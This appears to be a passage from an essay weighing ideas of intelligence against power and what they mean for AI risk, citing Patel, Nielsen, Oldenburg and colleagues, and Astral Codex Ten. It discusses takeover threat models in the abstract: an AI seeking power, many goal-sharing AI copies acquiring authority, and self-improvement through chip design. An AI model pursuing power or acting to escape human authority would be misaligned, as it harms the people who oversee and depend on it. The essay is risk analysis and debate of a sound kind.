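These arguments all concern what an AI might want and how well it could plan. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who had asked why AI made no discoveries, questions whether planning ability brings power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026), he recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. An acquaintance objected that this would make Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin the most intelligent people alive. Patel adds that it would also make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

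Patel concludes that he had defined power instead of intelligence. Political leaders are powerful because many people accept their authority and cooperate with them, not because they are the best planners. Physicists don't run the world, and Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but a country with many people like him built a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in the ordinary way, rather than a single AI to outwit the human race. He accepts that an AI could seek power, but doubts that training it to write code makes it much better at gaining power.

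Yudkowsky's definition largely avoids the Stalin problem because it divides results by resources. Stalin had a whole state at his disposal, so his efficiency may have been quite ordinary. But he was dangerous because of what he could do with that state, and a measure of efficiency leaves this out. Someone who wants to know how much harm a system could do needs to consider everything it can achieve with the computers, money and cooperation that people have given it. Efficiency matters mainly as a guide to what the system could do with more resources.

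A reader of Patel's essay replied that copying could make up for what a clever individual lacks. Thousands of nearly identical AIs with the same goals could combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's understanding of people, and they wouldn't need to win one another's trust as human allies do. This answers Patel's point about Trevithick, who couldn't copy himself. It doesn't show how the copies would gain authority over anyone else, although people may hand them that authority if automated companies are profitable.

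The danger doesn't require an AI to have its own aims either. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental problem is the power superintelligence would give whoever used it, because it would make dangerous technologies easier to create. He thinks many people who find a rebellious AI implausible have wrongly dismissed the whole risk for that reason. A search that found a lethal virus at a user's request would give its user that kind of power, whether we called the search blind, guided or intelligent.

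### One capacity or many?

The argument can avoid the word "intelligence", but people's ideas about intelligence still influence which risks they take seriously. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a spectrum between two views. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity that different systems have to different degrees, as Legg and Hutter assume in their formula. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each suited to particular surroundings, with no common scale. For example, a desert ant finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has walked, which works well on featureless ground but badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. Pluralists therefore see no sense in asking which method of navigation is more intelligent overall.

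When larger language models do better on many tests at once, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see better performance on those tests. Realists therefore tend to worry about a superintelligent agent, look for control methods that would work on any system, and favour rules based on a model's general capabilities. Pluralists are more concerned with harms in particular settings, such as biased decisions in criminal justice or job losses, and prefer rules for each use. Oldenburg and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act, which classifies risks by how people use a system, as an example of the pluralist approach. They stress that many researchers hold intermediate positions and worry about both kinds of harm.

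Fear of an intelligence explosion doesn't require the full realist view. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) compares intelligence to strength. There is no single substance called strength, but grip strength in one hand has a correlation of 0.76 with grip strength in the other. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American admissions test, have a correlation of 0.72. If steroids were kept in a box with a very tight lid, anyone strong enough to open it could become stronger still, whatever strength turns out to be. Similarly, an AI good enough at designing chips could help build a more capable AI. The post argues only that this makes an intelligence explosion a coherent idea, not that one will happen.

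Pluralism gives no assurance of safety, because it allows for a system that is superb at designing viruses and useless at everything else. Oldenburg and colleagues also object that if every successful way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists would learn more by asking how efficient a system is in its surroundings, how innovative it is compared with others, and how dangerous it is to them.
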